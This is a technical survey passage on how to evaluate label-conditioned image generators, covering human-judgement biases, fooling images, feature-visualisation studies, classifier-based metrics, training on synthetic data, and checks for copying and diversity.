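Knowing the label makes it easier to read an ambiguous picture as the intended class. Suppose a smudged digit fits an 8 twice as well as it fits a 3. A viewer with no reason to expect one digit more than the other should take it for an 8. Another viewer knows that the researchers asked for a 3, and thinks it nine times as likely that the generator drew a 3 as that it drew an 8. For this viewer, the odds of a 3 against an 8 are

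9/1 × 1/2 = 9/2

which makes a 3 about 82% likely. People read bad handwriting in much this way, and it serves them well. It is a poor way to test a generator, though, because the second viewer's answer comes mainly from the label.

*VITAL* (2025), which presents a method for visualising what a network responds to, includes a study of 58 people with three tasks. Participants rated how well a picture matched a given word, rated how well it matched a set of photographs, and described a picture in their own words. The paper warns that the first task, though typical, has the "largest implicit bias", because the word tells participants what the picture should show. Someone looking at a labelled grid is doing the same task without giving a rating, since the label also tells them what the pictures should show.

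Selecting which pictures to show can mislead viewers even if they judge each one fairly. A generator that draws a recognisable bird only one time in ten will still produce about ten in a hundred attempts, enough to fill a row in a paper. ContraNet's larger grids avoid this problem because they use random test images.

### Guessing the labels of fooling images

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested how much meaning people can find in pictures that seem to show nothing in particular. In the first of eight online experiments, 200 participants looked at 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for AlexNet. Each image came with two labels, the classifier's own and a random one from the other 47 images, and participants guessed which one the classifier had given. They chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected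 by chance.

The other experiments changed the images or the options, and in all eight a large majority of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable source of information about how machines classify images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the classifier. The table compares their figures with the original measure.

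| Images and options | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, classifier's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, classifier's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, one label and eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
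| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The first two columns of figures differ so much because the original measure has a low bar. With 48 labels, a participant counted as above chance after matching the classifier on two of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it exactly once counted as well. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would do:

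P(two or more matches) + ½ P(one match) ≈ 26.4% + 18.6% = 45%

None of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the classifier on as many as half of the images. Their average agreement was still about five times what guessing would give, so the images carried some information.

A simple model helps to show what kind of information this was. Suppose a viewer recognises a fraction r of the images and guesses blindly among k labels for the rest. The expected score is s = r + (1 − r)/k, and therefore

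r = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For the same 48 images, the score with two labels gives r ≈ 48% and the score with 48 labels gives r ≈ 8%. If people had either recognised an image or had no idea, the two values would be about equal. Most of the correct answers with two labels probably came from partial information, such as a yellowish blob looking more like a bagel than a pinwheel. (Searching through 48 labels is also more tiring, which may account for some of the difference.)

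### How the options and the selection change the score

In one of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people the same ten patterned images, with four labels for each, and varied only the wrong labels. For half the participants the wrong labels were random, and agreement with the classifier was 49.8%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. For the other half, the wrong labels named objects that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, a glowing orange curve that the classifier called "volcano" came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement in this group was 28.5%.

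They picked these alternatives by their own judgement to make the task hard, so there is no more reason to treat 28.5% as the true recognition rate than 49.8%. The choice of options matters in the same way when people judge label-conditioned images. A red smear is enough for a viewer to choose "STOP" over "Ahead only", but the viewer needs to make out the shape or the symbol if the options are "STOP", "Yield", "No Entry" and "Speed limit 30", which all contain red.

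Dujmović and colleagues also measured how the choice of images affects agreement between people and the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each class. For ten classes, 100 people picked the image most like the class and the one least like it. Two new groups of 100 then labelled either the best images or the worst ones, choosing between the classifier's label and random alternatives. Agreement was far above chance for the best images and significantly below chance for the worst, although the classifier was equally confident about both. Showing only the best images would have suggested that the classifier had learned a concept of a penguin similar to people's.

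People agreed with the classifier no more often than chance when shown static that it had labelled as digits, or static that the researchers themselves had generated to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18. Zhou and Firestone's finding therefore holds for only some kinds of fooling image.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could easily have named the classes without some idea of the options. They distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. In a forced choice, viewers must pick one of the listed answers and cannot express this difference. Someone who thinks a picture looks vaguely like a stop sign will press "STOP", and so will someone who sees a stop sign.

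### Whether pictures help people predict a network

People may recognise a picture easily and still learn little from it about the network. A more direct test is whether seeing the picture helps them predict what the network will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using feature visualisations of units inside Inception-V1. Participants saw visualisations for one unit, then chose which of two photographs they thought would activate it strongly.

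With visualisations as references, ten participants were right 82% of the time, compared with close to 50% when they saw no reference pictures. With real photographs that strongly activate the unit, the same participants were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came nearly four seconds faster on average. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with visualisations and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on units that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, though such small groups could easily miss a moderate difference.

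Participants can often pick the right photograph without knowing which part of it matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore made two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square over a different place, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. They were right 67% of the time with visualisations, about as often with photographs or a mixture of the two, and 60% of the time with no reference images. Simply choosing the copy whose main object was still visible was right about 63% of the time.

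With the visualisations, people guessed correctly about seven percentage points more often than with the photograph alone. A generated stop sign would have to pass a similar test by helping viewers predict whether covering the word or the corners lowers the classifier's score more.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the simpler task with nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Real photographs helped people more than visualisations did for every network. Visualisations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped more than those from an ordinary one, so the clearer pictures from such classifiers seem to carry more usable information.

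The first version of the task used the photographs with the most extreme activations in the dataset. For two networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by using photographs from around the 99th percentile, and accuracy with visualisations as references dropped nearly to chance. This fits the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues, since an image that maximises a function need not reveal much about the function's lower values.

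Better visualisation methods may help viewers judge more accurately. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared four conditions, including one without visualisations, in a similar study of 174 people and three networks. Both the condition and the network significantly affected how often participants chose correctly.

### Why the baseline matters

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task. Participants usually see two sets of reference images, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. They can therefore get the right answer by rejecting the photograph that resembles the weakly activating set, without understanding what the unit responds to.

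To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants). In the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and this transformer 80%. Measured from these baselines, the transformer comes out ahead, with a gain of about 26 percentage points against 23 for ResNet-50.

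They replaced the forced choice with two open tasks and analysed answers from 377 people about six vision transformers. In one task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. Features from DINOv2, a widely used image model, received the highest confidence ratings of the six. But they ranked last for correct clicks and for agreement between participants' descriptions, so a viewer's confidence is evidently weak evidence that they have understood a picture.

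The baseline problem could be worse for label-conditioned images, because a class has a familiar name and most units don't. Someone predicting which of two photographs a classifier will label "bird" can answer from the word alone. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021), written for researchers who work on language, makes the general point that people find a model easier to predict when its outputs match what they already expect. A fair study of label-conditioned images would need a comparison group that receives only the label, and photographs that the classifier gets wrong, since the class name doesn't help people predict those.

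Another group could receive irrelevant pictures. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of explanation methods that showed some participants heat maps unrelated to the model, to control for the possibility that people try harder whenever they receive an explanation.

### Images on which models disagree

Human judgement can also help to choose between classifiers, if researchers design the images for that purpose. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images that one classifier labels as one class and another classifier labels as a different class. For models A and B and classes a and b, they looked for an image x with a high value of

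c(x) = min{ p_A(a | x), 1 − p_A(b | x), p_B(b | x), 1 − p_B(a | x) }

Here p_A(a | x) is the probability model A gives that x contains class a. The models assign a probability to each class separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. Suppose model A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, while model B gives 0.05 for a 7 and 0.8 for a 3. The four terms are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, so c is the smallest of them, 0.8. Golan and colleagues started from noise, changed the pixels to raise c, and accepted an image as controversial enough once c reached 0.75.

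At least one of the two models must be wrong about such an image. If people see a 7, their answer counts against model B, and if they see no digit, it counts against both.

For MNIST, 30 people judged 720 of these images, made from all 36 pairs of nine models, along with 100 real test digits. They rated the probability of each of the ten digits on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and could give all ten zero. Images made from two ordinary classifiers usually looked meaningless, even when one of the classifiers had trained on additional images without digits. But when an ordinary classifier was paired with a model that has a separate generative network for each digit, nearly all the images were recognisable digits, and people saw the digit that the generative model had assigned.

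This generative model also predicted people's ratings best over the whole set, but the ordinary classifiers predicted the ratings better on the real test digits alone. A second study tested seven models on CIFAR-10. Each of its 60 participants rated 420 controversial images and 60 real ones. A network trained both to classify images and to model what they look like predicted the ratings best overall, but again a different model did best on the real photographs. No model in either study predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

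Unlike ContraNet's pictures, a controversial image could distinguish two classifiers that agreed on the label of every photograph. But these images are unlike anything in the training data, so people's answers show which classifier responds to strange images in a more human way. That may not be the classifier that uses more human features on photographs.

### A blind protocol

Golan and colleagues' rating procedure needs few changes to test label-conditioned images. Before looking at any output, the researchers fix the labels, the number of pictures for each label and the random seed, and keep every picture they generate. For label swaps, they choose the input photographs at random, leaving out those that already belong to the requested class. A program then mixes the generated pictures with real test images of the same size and shuffles them separately for each viewer. The viewers, who have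 not worked on the model, see neither the requested label nor any sign of which images are real.

For each image, viewers can choose any class in the dataset or "none of these". MNIST has ten classes, so viewers need only eleven options. For GTSRB, they would need a chart with a clean drawing of all 43 signs, since few people know every name. Asking viewers to describe the image in their own words would avoid suggesting answers, but someone would then have to decide whether "round red sign" counts as "No Vehicles". Colin and colleagues used neural networks to score how well descriptions matched images and each other, so the result depends partly on what those networks have learned.

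For low-resolution datasets such as CIFAR-10, viewers' accuracy on real images is a necessary baseline. A score of 85% on generated images is close to the best possible if viewers correctly name 90% of the real ones, but clearly short of it if they name 99%. Including some images without any class, such as static or blends of two signs, also helps, because a viewer who sees digits in static will probably see them in a smeared digit too.

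Viewers' wrong answers are also worth reporting because they can suggest how the generator failed. For example, a generator might receive a photograph of a "Yield" sign with the label "STOP". If viewers answer "Yield", the generator has probably ignored the label. An answer of "none of these" suggests that it responded to the label by spoiling the picture. If they answer "No Entry", it may have learned the colours of a stop sign without its shape or lettering.

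### What 64 correct answers would establish

Suppose researchers used this procedure on 64 pictures that ContraNet had generated from 64 random photographs under a single label, and the viewers named all 64 correctly. If each picture independently has a probability p of being recognisable, the probability of a perfect score is p⁶⁴. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

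p⁶⁴ = 0.05

p = 0.05^(1/64) = exp(−2.996 / 64) ≈ 0.954

At any lower recognition rate, a perfect score would happen less than one time in twenty. At a rate of 90%, it would happen about once in 850 attempts. A single mistake lowers the bound to about 92.8%.

The sample size in this calculation is the number of pictures. If eight viewers each identify the same eight pictures, they give 64 answers, but the sample size is still eight, and a perfect score puts the lower bound at only 0.05^(1/8), or about 69%. Adding viewers makes the verdict on each picture more reliable but doesn't show how the generator does on other photographs. The researchers should therefore combine the answers for each picture into one verdict, for instance by majority vote.

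The bound of 95% also applies only to the label tested, because the photographs were sampled at random and the label was not. The result extends to similar photographs under the same label, but 64 good pictures under "Speed limit 20" are no evidence about "Yield". A generator that drew two of GTSRB's 43 signs perfectly and failed on the others would get full marks on those two labels, although its average over all labels would be below 5%.

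Choosing a random label for each of the 64 pictures would extend the bound to the average over all labels, but a generator can have a high average and still fail completely on one label. A generator that drew 42 of the 43 signs perfectly but never drew a recognisable "Yield" sign would average 97.7%. Its chance of a perfect score on the 64 pictures would be (42/43)⁶⁴, or about 22%.

Testing every label separately takes many more pictures. For one label considered alone, 59 correct answers out of 59 are enough for a lower bound of 95%. To have 95% confidence in all 43 bounds at once, researchers can divide the 5% risk of error equally among the labels, which requires

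0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 / 43

and therefore n = 132 pictures for each label, or 5,676 in total, with no mistakes. For the ten MNIST digits, the same calculation gives 104 pictures each. That makes 1,040 in total, not many more than the 820 images that every participant rated in Golan and colleagues' first study.

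## Measuring class content without relying on the eye

Testing every GTSRB label with human viewers takes thousands of pictures, but a classifier can label that many in minutes. The simplest automatic measure uses a classifier that played no part in training the generator. Researchers generate images under known labels, run the classifier on them and count how often it gives the label they requested:

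A = (1/N) Σ 1[C(G(y_i, z_i)) = y_i]

C is the separate classifier, G is the generator, and y_i and z_i are the requested label and the noise for image i. The bracket is 1 if the classifier's label matches the requested label and 0 if it doesn't. The same measure could cover all 1,806 label swaps that ContraNet can make between traffic signs if a code from a photograph replaced the noise.

### Agreement with a separate classifier

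Odena and colleagues tested their generated images with an Inception network trained on ImageNet photographs, which gave the requested label to 10.1% of them. They used a separate network because the generator is trained to make the discriminator's own classifier predict the requested label, so a high score from that classifier would show only that the training had worked.

Shrinking the generated images from 128 to 32 pixels and enlarging them again reduced the classifier's agreement with the intended labels to 5.0%. If the generator had produced only blurry enlargements, this would have made little difference, so the fine detail must have carried some information about the class. The same treatment reduced accuracy on real photographs from 81% to 24%.

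Blind guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, which is too low a baseline for the 10.1% that Odena and colleagues report. They trained 100 separate generators on ten classes each, so the label first determines which generator draws the image. If each generator then ignored the label and drew its ten classes at random, as clearly as in real photographs, one image in ten would show the requested class. Inception would recognise 81% of those, for a score of about 8%. The actual images were much less clear than photographs, so the generators probably did use the label, but 10.1% is weaker evidence of this than it would be if the right baseline were 0.1%.

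*Guiding InfoGAN with Semi-Supervision* (Spurr, Aksan and Hilliges, 2017) used the measure to find out how many labels a generator needs. Its GAN, ss-InfoGAN, trains on a full set of images, only a few of them labelled. On MNIST, labelling 132 of the 60,000 digits was enough for a visible benefit, and agreement rose faster during training with more labels.

The measuring classifier was trained on the test set and checked on the training set, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The generator had learned from the training set, so a classifier trained on the same images might have been unusually accurate on the generator's pictures. Reversing the sets removes this bias, but it does not detect copying, because a classifier trained on other images of digits would still recognise a seven copied from the training set.

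High agreement between classifiers and requested labels is now common, at least for easy classes. *GenSyn10* (2026) describes 60,000 small images that three generators produced for the CIFAR-10 classes. Classifiers trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs agreed with the requested label on up to 96.86% of the images. The paper concludes that the images preserve "semantic content", which is a claim about class content, but the score is mainly evidence of label control.

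Agreement between a classifier's predictions and the intended labels ignores repetition, so a generator with a single good picture per class could score 100%. Classifiers also respond to features that people would not use, which is why a separate classifier's confidence was a poor check on the images of Santurkar and colleagues. The risk of a misleading score is greatest when the generator was trained against a classifier similar to the one used to measure it.

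Generated images can also differ from photographs in ways unrelated to class. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used several generators to recreate ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A classifier trained to tell real images from generated ones did so within each class with high but imperfect accuracy. A generated leopard may therefore have all the features of a leopard along with traces of the generator.

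### Training on generated images and testing on real ones

A more demanding measure is to train a new classifier only on generated images, using the requested labels as the correct answers, and then test it on real photographs. If the generator produces the same stop sign every time, the classifier will have trouble recognizing stop signs in rain, in shadow or at an angle.

*Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) defines both measures for nine kinds of medical scan. It also takes the classifier trained on real scans and tests it on other real scans, as a reference for how much agreement one could expect.

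Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, brought the reversed test to full-size ImageNet generators, though they note that researchers had already invented it at least four times. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. The replacement should make no difference if the generator has learned the distribution of images for each label, since by Bayes' theorem

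p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

where p(x | y) is the distribution the generator is supposed to have learned. At 256 by 256 pixels, the classifier trained on photographs labelled 73.09% of the real validation images correctly. The one trained on images from BigGAN-deep, then among the best generators, managed 42.65%. For hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas, its accuracy was zero.

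Ravuri and Vinyals also varied the range of random numbers that BigGAN-deep starts from. Redrawing any number that falls outside the range makes the images cleaner but more alike. The Inception Score rewards images that a classifier labels confidently, and with the narrowest range they tried, the generated images scored 339, higher than the 332 of real photographs. But a classifier trained on those images labelled only 5.11% of real photographs correctly, so they were nearly useless for learning what the classes look like.

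A good result in this test is also limited evidence, because a generator that memorised the training set would score as well as the real data, as would the lookup table that returns stored photographs. Ravuri and Vinyals also describe a generator that produces perfect images some of the time and noise the rest of the time. A classifier trained on its output could still learn the classes from the good images, and the noise would do no harm because no real photograph resembles it.

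### How plausible pictures can omit much of a class

The two measures can rank generators in opposite orders. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (Wang, Schmedding and Huber, 2023) applied both measures to CIFAR-10 and to a tenth of ImageNet, with 128 images for each of its 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and generator | Trained on real, tested on generated | Trained on generated, tested on real | Trained on real, tested on real |
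|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LSGM | 93.54 | 85.57 | 91.80 |
| CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL | 98.68 | 78.94 | 91.80 |
| ImageNet subset, ADM | 71.11 | 43.79 | 57.67 |
| ImageNet subset, StyleGAN-XL | 71.11 | 31.55 | 57.67 |

StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and ADM, a diffusion model, both generate images for a requested label. LSGM, another diffusion model, does not take labels, so Wang and colleagues used a classifier to label its images afterwards.

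On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had the highest agreement, but its images were worse for training. The classifier trained on photographs labelled them correctly more often than its own training photographs, on which it scored 96.34%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to missing variety, because generators tend to leave out rare but plausible cases such as a car in the sea. A photograph of a dog in a red hat was among the hardest real images for the classifier trained on StyleGAN-XL's output.

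An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 60% of the real bird photographs in a dataset show perched birds, 30% show flying birds and 10% show swimming birds. Under the label "bird", a generator draws only perched birds, and draws them well. A classifier trained on photographs recognises 95% of perched birds, 90% of flying ones and 80% of swimming ones, so its accuracy on real birds is

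0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 92%

On the generated birds, which are all perched, it scores 95%. A classifier trained on the generated birds also recognises 95% of real perched birds, but only half of the flying ones and a fifth of the swimming ones:

0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

Someone looking at a page of the generated images would see nothing wrong, since every picture shows a convincing bird. The drop from 92% to 74% reveals the problem but understates it. The generator has left out the flying birds, which make up 40% of the class, but the classifier still recognizes some of them because they share features with perched birds.

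For their CIFAR-10 figures, Wang and colleagues kept only generated images that another classifier labelled with a probability above 0.8. This filter raises agreement and may also remove some of the variety, since classifiers tend to assign lower probabilities to unusual pictures, such as a dog in a hat. The same pattern appears in the ImageNet subset, where they did not filter the images, so the filter cannot be the whole explanation.

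### Better-looking generators

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025, using 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes and only the class name as the prompt. Classifiers trained on images from the newer models tended to label fewer real photographs correctly, even though the models had improved at following prompts and at visual quality.

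Lack of variety was only part of the cause. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep an object's shape but remove its colour and texture, and restricted others to 9-by-9-pixel patches. The gap between training on real and generated images was much narrower with depth maps than with patches. The generators had apparently captured the classes' shapes fairly well but their textures badly, which a viewer who recognises a fox by its outline could easily miss.

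The result also depends on how strongly the prompt guides the generator. In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) studied generators sped up to draw an image in a few steps. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, a classifier trained on images from one of these generators, FLUX.2-klein, was 17.1% accurate on real photographs. They then retrained only the generator's first step to imitate the slower model it was based on, without the guidance that exaggerates the effect of the prompt, and accuracy rose to 43.8%. With the slower model's usual guidance, it reached only 20.1%. Strong guidance seems to make images more typical of their label but less varied.

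Increasing the number of images from 100 to 1,281 per class made little difference for the unmodified generator, as one would expect if the additional images were much like the first hundred. Varied prompts did help. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 100 images each, the unmodified generator came within 2.7 percentage points of the modified one when it used descriptions written by a language model, while the modified generator still used simple prompts containing the class name.

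The unmodified generator could therefore produce much of the variety that was missing from its images when given only a class name. A low score shows that the images generated for a label omit something, but it is weaker evidence that the model never learned what is missing.

In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) report that training on generated images gave higher accuracy than training on real ones when they used four times as many. Training on the real ImageNet-100 photographs gave an accuracy of 77.26%. Training on images from their best generator gave 79.26% with the larger set and 69.40% with the same number of images as the real set.

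However, that generator works from a real photograph rather than a label. It receives 768 numbers that a pre-trained network, DINOv2, has computed from the photograph, so the photographs supply much of the variety. A comparable generator that received only the class label reached 68.5% at best. ContraNet's code could inflate its score in the same way. To test what ContraNet's generator has learned about a class, researchers would have to train a classifier on its swapped images and leave out its reconstructions.

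### Useful images that look abstract

Images can also look wrong to a person and still be good training material. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, wanted several organisations to train a classifier together without sharing their images. Each participant uses the same pre-trained encoder to turn every image into 128 numbers, then adds up statistics for each class. A server combines the totals, adds noise to protect privacy, and obtains a mean and a covariance for each class. It draws new sets of 128 numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and a decoder turns each set into an image.

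The mean and covariance of a class contain 8,384 numbers (128 + 128 × 129/2), fewer than the 12,288 values in one 64 × 64 colour image. Hoefler and colleagues found the resulting images clearly recognisable for satellite photographs and blood cells. They describe the images as "more abstract representations" for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, and for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

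Classifiers trained only on these abstract images correctly labelled about 62% of real ImageNette photographs and 29% of real CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with 10% and 1% for guessing. The images evidently contain much of the information about their classes, though far from all of it. It is less certain how unrecognisable they are, because "more abstract" is the researchers' own description and isn't based on a test with viewers.

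Hoefler and colleagues suggest that the images preserve local textures, which classifiers are known to rely on. They also cite the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, but that comparison is weaker. Even if a classifier trained on photographs accepts such patterns, one trained on the patterns might not recognise photographs.

Dataset distillation pursues usefulness directly. It looks for a small set of images S that makes a classifier trained on it as accurate as possible on real data:

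S* = argmin_S L_real(θ(S))

θ(S) stands for the weights that a classifier has after training on S, and L_real is its loss on real images. Training a new classifier after every change to S would take too long, so many methods instead adjust the images until they push a classifier's weights in the same direction as real photographs do. Nothing in this objective rewards a picture that people can recognise. Some methods restrict the search to images that a pre-trained generator can produce, which brings back an image prior. Adamkiewicz and colleagues note that such methods often achieve high accuracy with a fraction of the original data, at a high computational cost.

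Hoefler and colleagues compared their system with FedSD2C, a distillation-based system that optimises its images through a pre-trained autoencoder. FedSD2C reached 57.24% on ImageNette when the classes were spread most evenly among the participants, of the settings tested.

Training a classifier on generated images measures how much it can learn from them about the real class, whether or not people would use the same information. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise foxes by the texture of their fur from images that contain no complete fox. Those images would score well, but they would be poor evidence of class content if that means the features by which people recognise a fox.

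### A label with the wrong meaning

When the label is a word, the generator may attach it to the wrong thing. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examined a synthetic version of ImageNet whose creator had inserted each class name into the prompt "a photo of …, realistic, high quality" and generated the images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The images for "turnstile", which in ImageNet means a gate with rotating arms, showed a musical band, apparently because there is a band called Turnstile. Those for "redbone", a breed of hound, showed people. The images for "ski" and "ski mask" also showed people, and those for "ski" contained no skis.

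They found these errors with an object detector, a model that names and locates the things in an image. For a prompt t with K generated images, the frequency of a concept c is

P(c | t) = (1/K) Σ 1[c appears in image k]

They also counted how often two concepts appear together. The detector found dreadlocks alongside beanies, masks and skis, and they traced this combination back to the images and found the faulty classes. A person looking at those images would have noticed the band immediately, but checking 100 pictures for each of 1,000 classes by eye is tedious, and a page of selected samples might not include the class "turnstile".

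A label can still control the image in a narrow sense despite such an error. The word "turnstile" reliably changes the picture, and it may produce a band every time. The generator may even be able to draw the gate if the prompt mentions a subway entrance. But the label is not correctly connected to the class the dataset's creators intended.

Suppose a generator given the label "turnstile" draws the band of that name instead of the gate. A classifier trained on real ImageNet would expose the error, because it would be unlikely to label a picture of a band "turnstile". Training a classifier on the generated images and testing it on photos of real gates would also expose it. But a classifier trained and tested on the generated images could score very well, because the band would be labeled "turnstile" in both sets. ContraNet is less prone to this problem because its labels are positions in a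 list rather than words that could be misunderstood.

### Checking for copies

Training on generated images cannot distinguish a generator that has learned a class from one that has memorised it. A nearest-neighbour check addresses this by finding the distance from each generated image g to the closest training image:

d(g) = min_t ‖φ(g) − φ(t)‖

The function φ can return an image's pixels or the features that a pre-trained network extracts from them. Pixels are simpler, but shifting a copied image slightly to one side can make its pixel values quite different from the original's. Features change little under small shifts, but two different stop signs may also have nearly identical features.

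Real images left out of training provide a reference for judging how close generated images are to the training images. Suppose 10 of 1,000 left-out images lie within a distance of 3 of some training image. If 200 of 1,000 generated images lie that close, the generator is probably copying. A moderate excess is harder to interpret, because a generator that draws only typical members of a class will also stay close to the training images.

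For GTSRB, the reference photographs must show different physical signs from the training photographs. If some of the 30 frames of a sign were in the training set and others in the reference set, the reference distances would be tiny, and near-copies would look normal.

Another approach is to train a classifier on both real and generated images. Exact copies of the real images would add nothing new, so an improvement in the classifier suggests that the generator has contributed something. When Ravuri and Vinyals tried this, the least varied BigGAN-deep images raised top-five accuracy (how often the classifier's first five guesses include the right label) by about 0.2 percentage points. Other generated images lowered it.

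Karthikeyan and colleagues had more success with their label-conditioned generator, whose images raised accuracy from 77.26% to 79.62%. This gain doesn't prove that the images added new content, because mixup, which only blends pairs of training photographs, raised accuracy to 81.58%.

Copying is an unlikely explanation for the abstract images of Hoefler and colleagues. They ran a membership inference attack, which tries to detect whether a particular photograph was in the private data. Its AUROC was 0.501, no better than guessing. A stronger attack might do better, but a few thousand noisy numbers averaged over a whole class can hold little information about any one photograph.

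### Measuring variety within a class

Odena and colleagues measured repetition with a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales. For each class, they took 100 random pairs of generated images and averaged their similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1. The average over all classes was 0.18 for generated images and 0.05 for real ones. They counted a class as varied if its average was below 0.25, the value for the least varied class of real photographs. By this measure, 84.7% of the generated classes were varied.

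This standard is lenient. A class whose real photographs average 0.05 would pass if its generated images averaged 0.24, even though the generated images would be far more alike. Any kind of variation also improves the score, so images of unrelated objects or of static would count as diverse.

Repetition and poor images often went together. Of the classes that failed the variety test, 74% also had an agreement of 1% or less with the Inception network. The collapsed generators mostly repeated bad images, whereas BigGAN-deep with a narrow range of noise repeated good ones.

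Recall and coverage compare the variety of generated images with that of real ones. Bartkowiak and colleagues calculate them within each class, from 500 real and 500 generated images, using features from a pre-trained network. They draw a ball around each image that reaches its fifth-nearest neighbour in its own set, real or generated. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside a ball around a real one. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside a ball around a generated one. Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image.

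In a small example, each bird picture has a position on a scale from perched to flying. Ten real pictures are at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and five generated pictures are at 39, 41, 43, 45 and 47. For simplicity, each picture's ball reaches only to its nearest neighbour of the same kind, so the radius is 10 for real pictures and 2 for generated ones. Every generated picture is within 10 of a real one, so precision is 100%. Only the real picture at 40 is within 2 of a generated one, so recall is 10%. The balls around the real pictures at 30, 40 and 50 contain generated pictures, so coverage is 30%.

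Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images show a milder version of the same pattern. StyleGAN-XL had higher precision than LSGM (0.75 against 0.66) but much lower recall (0.34 against 0.65), which fits its worse result as training data. On the ImageNet subset, however, ADM and StyleGAN-XL had nearly the same recall (0.61 and 0.58), but the classifiers trained on their images differed by 12 percentage points in accuracy. Bartkowiak and colleagues also found that recall correlates with accuracy across whole sets of images but does not reliably predict it for individual classes. Low recall is a good reason to look for missing kinds of bird, but measuring recall can't replace training a classifier.

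### Comparing the measures

These measures all use classifiers to examine the generated images, but their scores do not show which features a classifier relies on when it labels a photograph.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a separate classifier | Images that do not match the requested label | Repetition, copying, and features that only classifiers respond to | Label control |
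| Training on generated images, testing on real ones | Missing variety, wrong textures and wrong label meanings | Copying, and whether people could recognise the images | Class content, if people use the same features |
| Counting concepts with an object detector | Labels attached to the wrong thing | Anything the detector cannot name, including fine details of shape | Label control and class content |
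| Nearest-neighbour check | Copies and near-copies of training images | Blends of several images | Class content, by testing whether memorisation explains the pictures |
| Similarity between pairs of generated images | One picture repeated throughout a class | Whether the variation belongs to the class | Class content |
| Recall and coverage | Kinds of real image that the generator leaves out | Differences that the feature network ignores | Class content |

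## Whether a model that can draw a class can also recognise it

ContraNet's pictures are weak evidence about its classifier because a separate network draws them. Other models both draw and classify images, so researchers can test more directly whether the images a model draws are related to how it labels real ones.

Many of these models classify by generation. They estimate p(x | y), the probability of an image x given a label y, and use Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. The probability of the image itself is the same for every label, so the rule reduces to

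ŷ = argmax_y [log p(x | y) + log p(y)]

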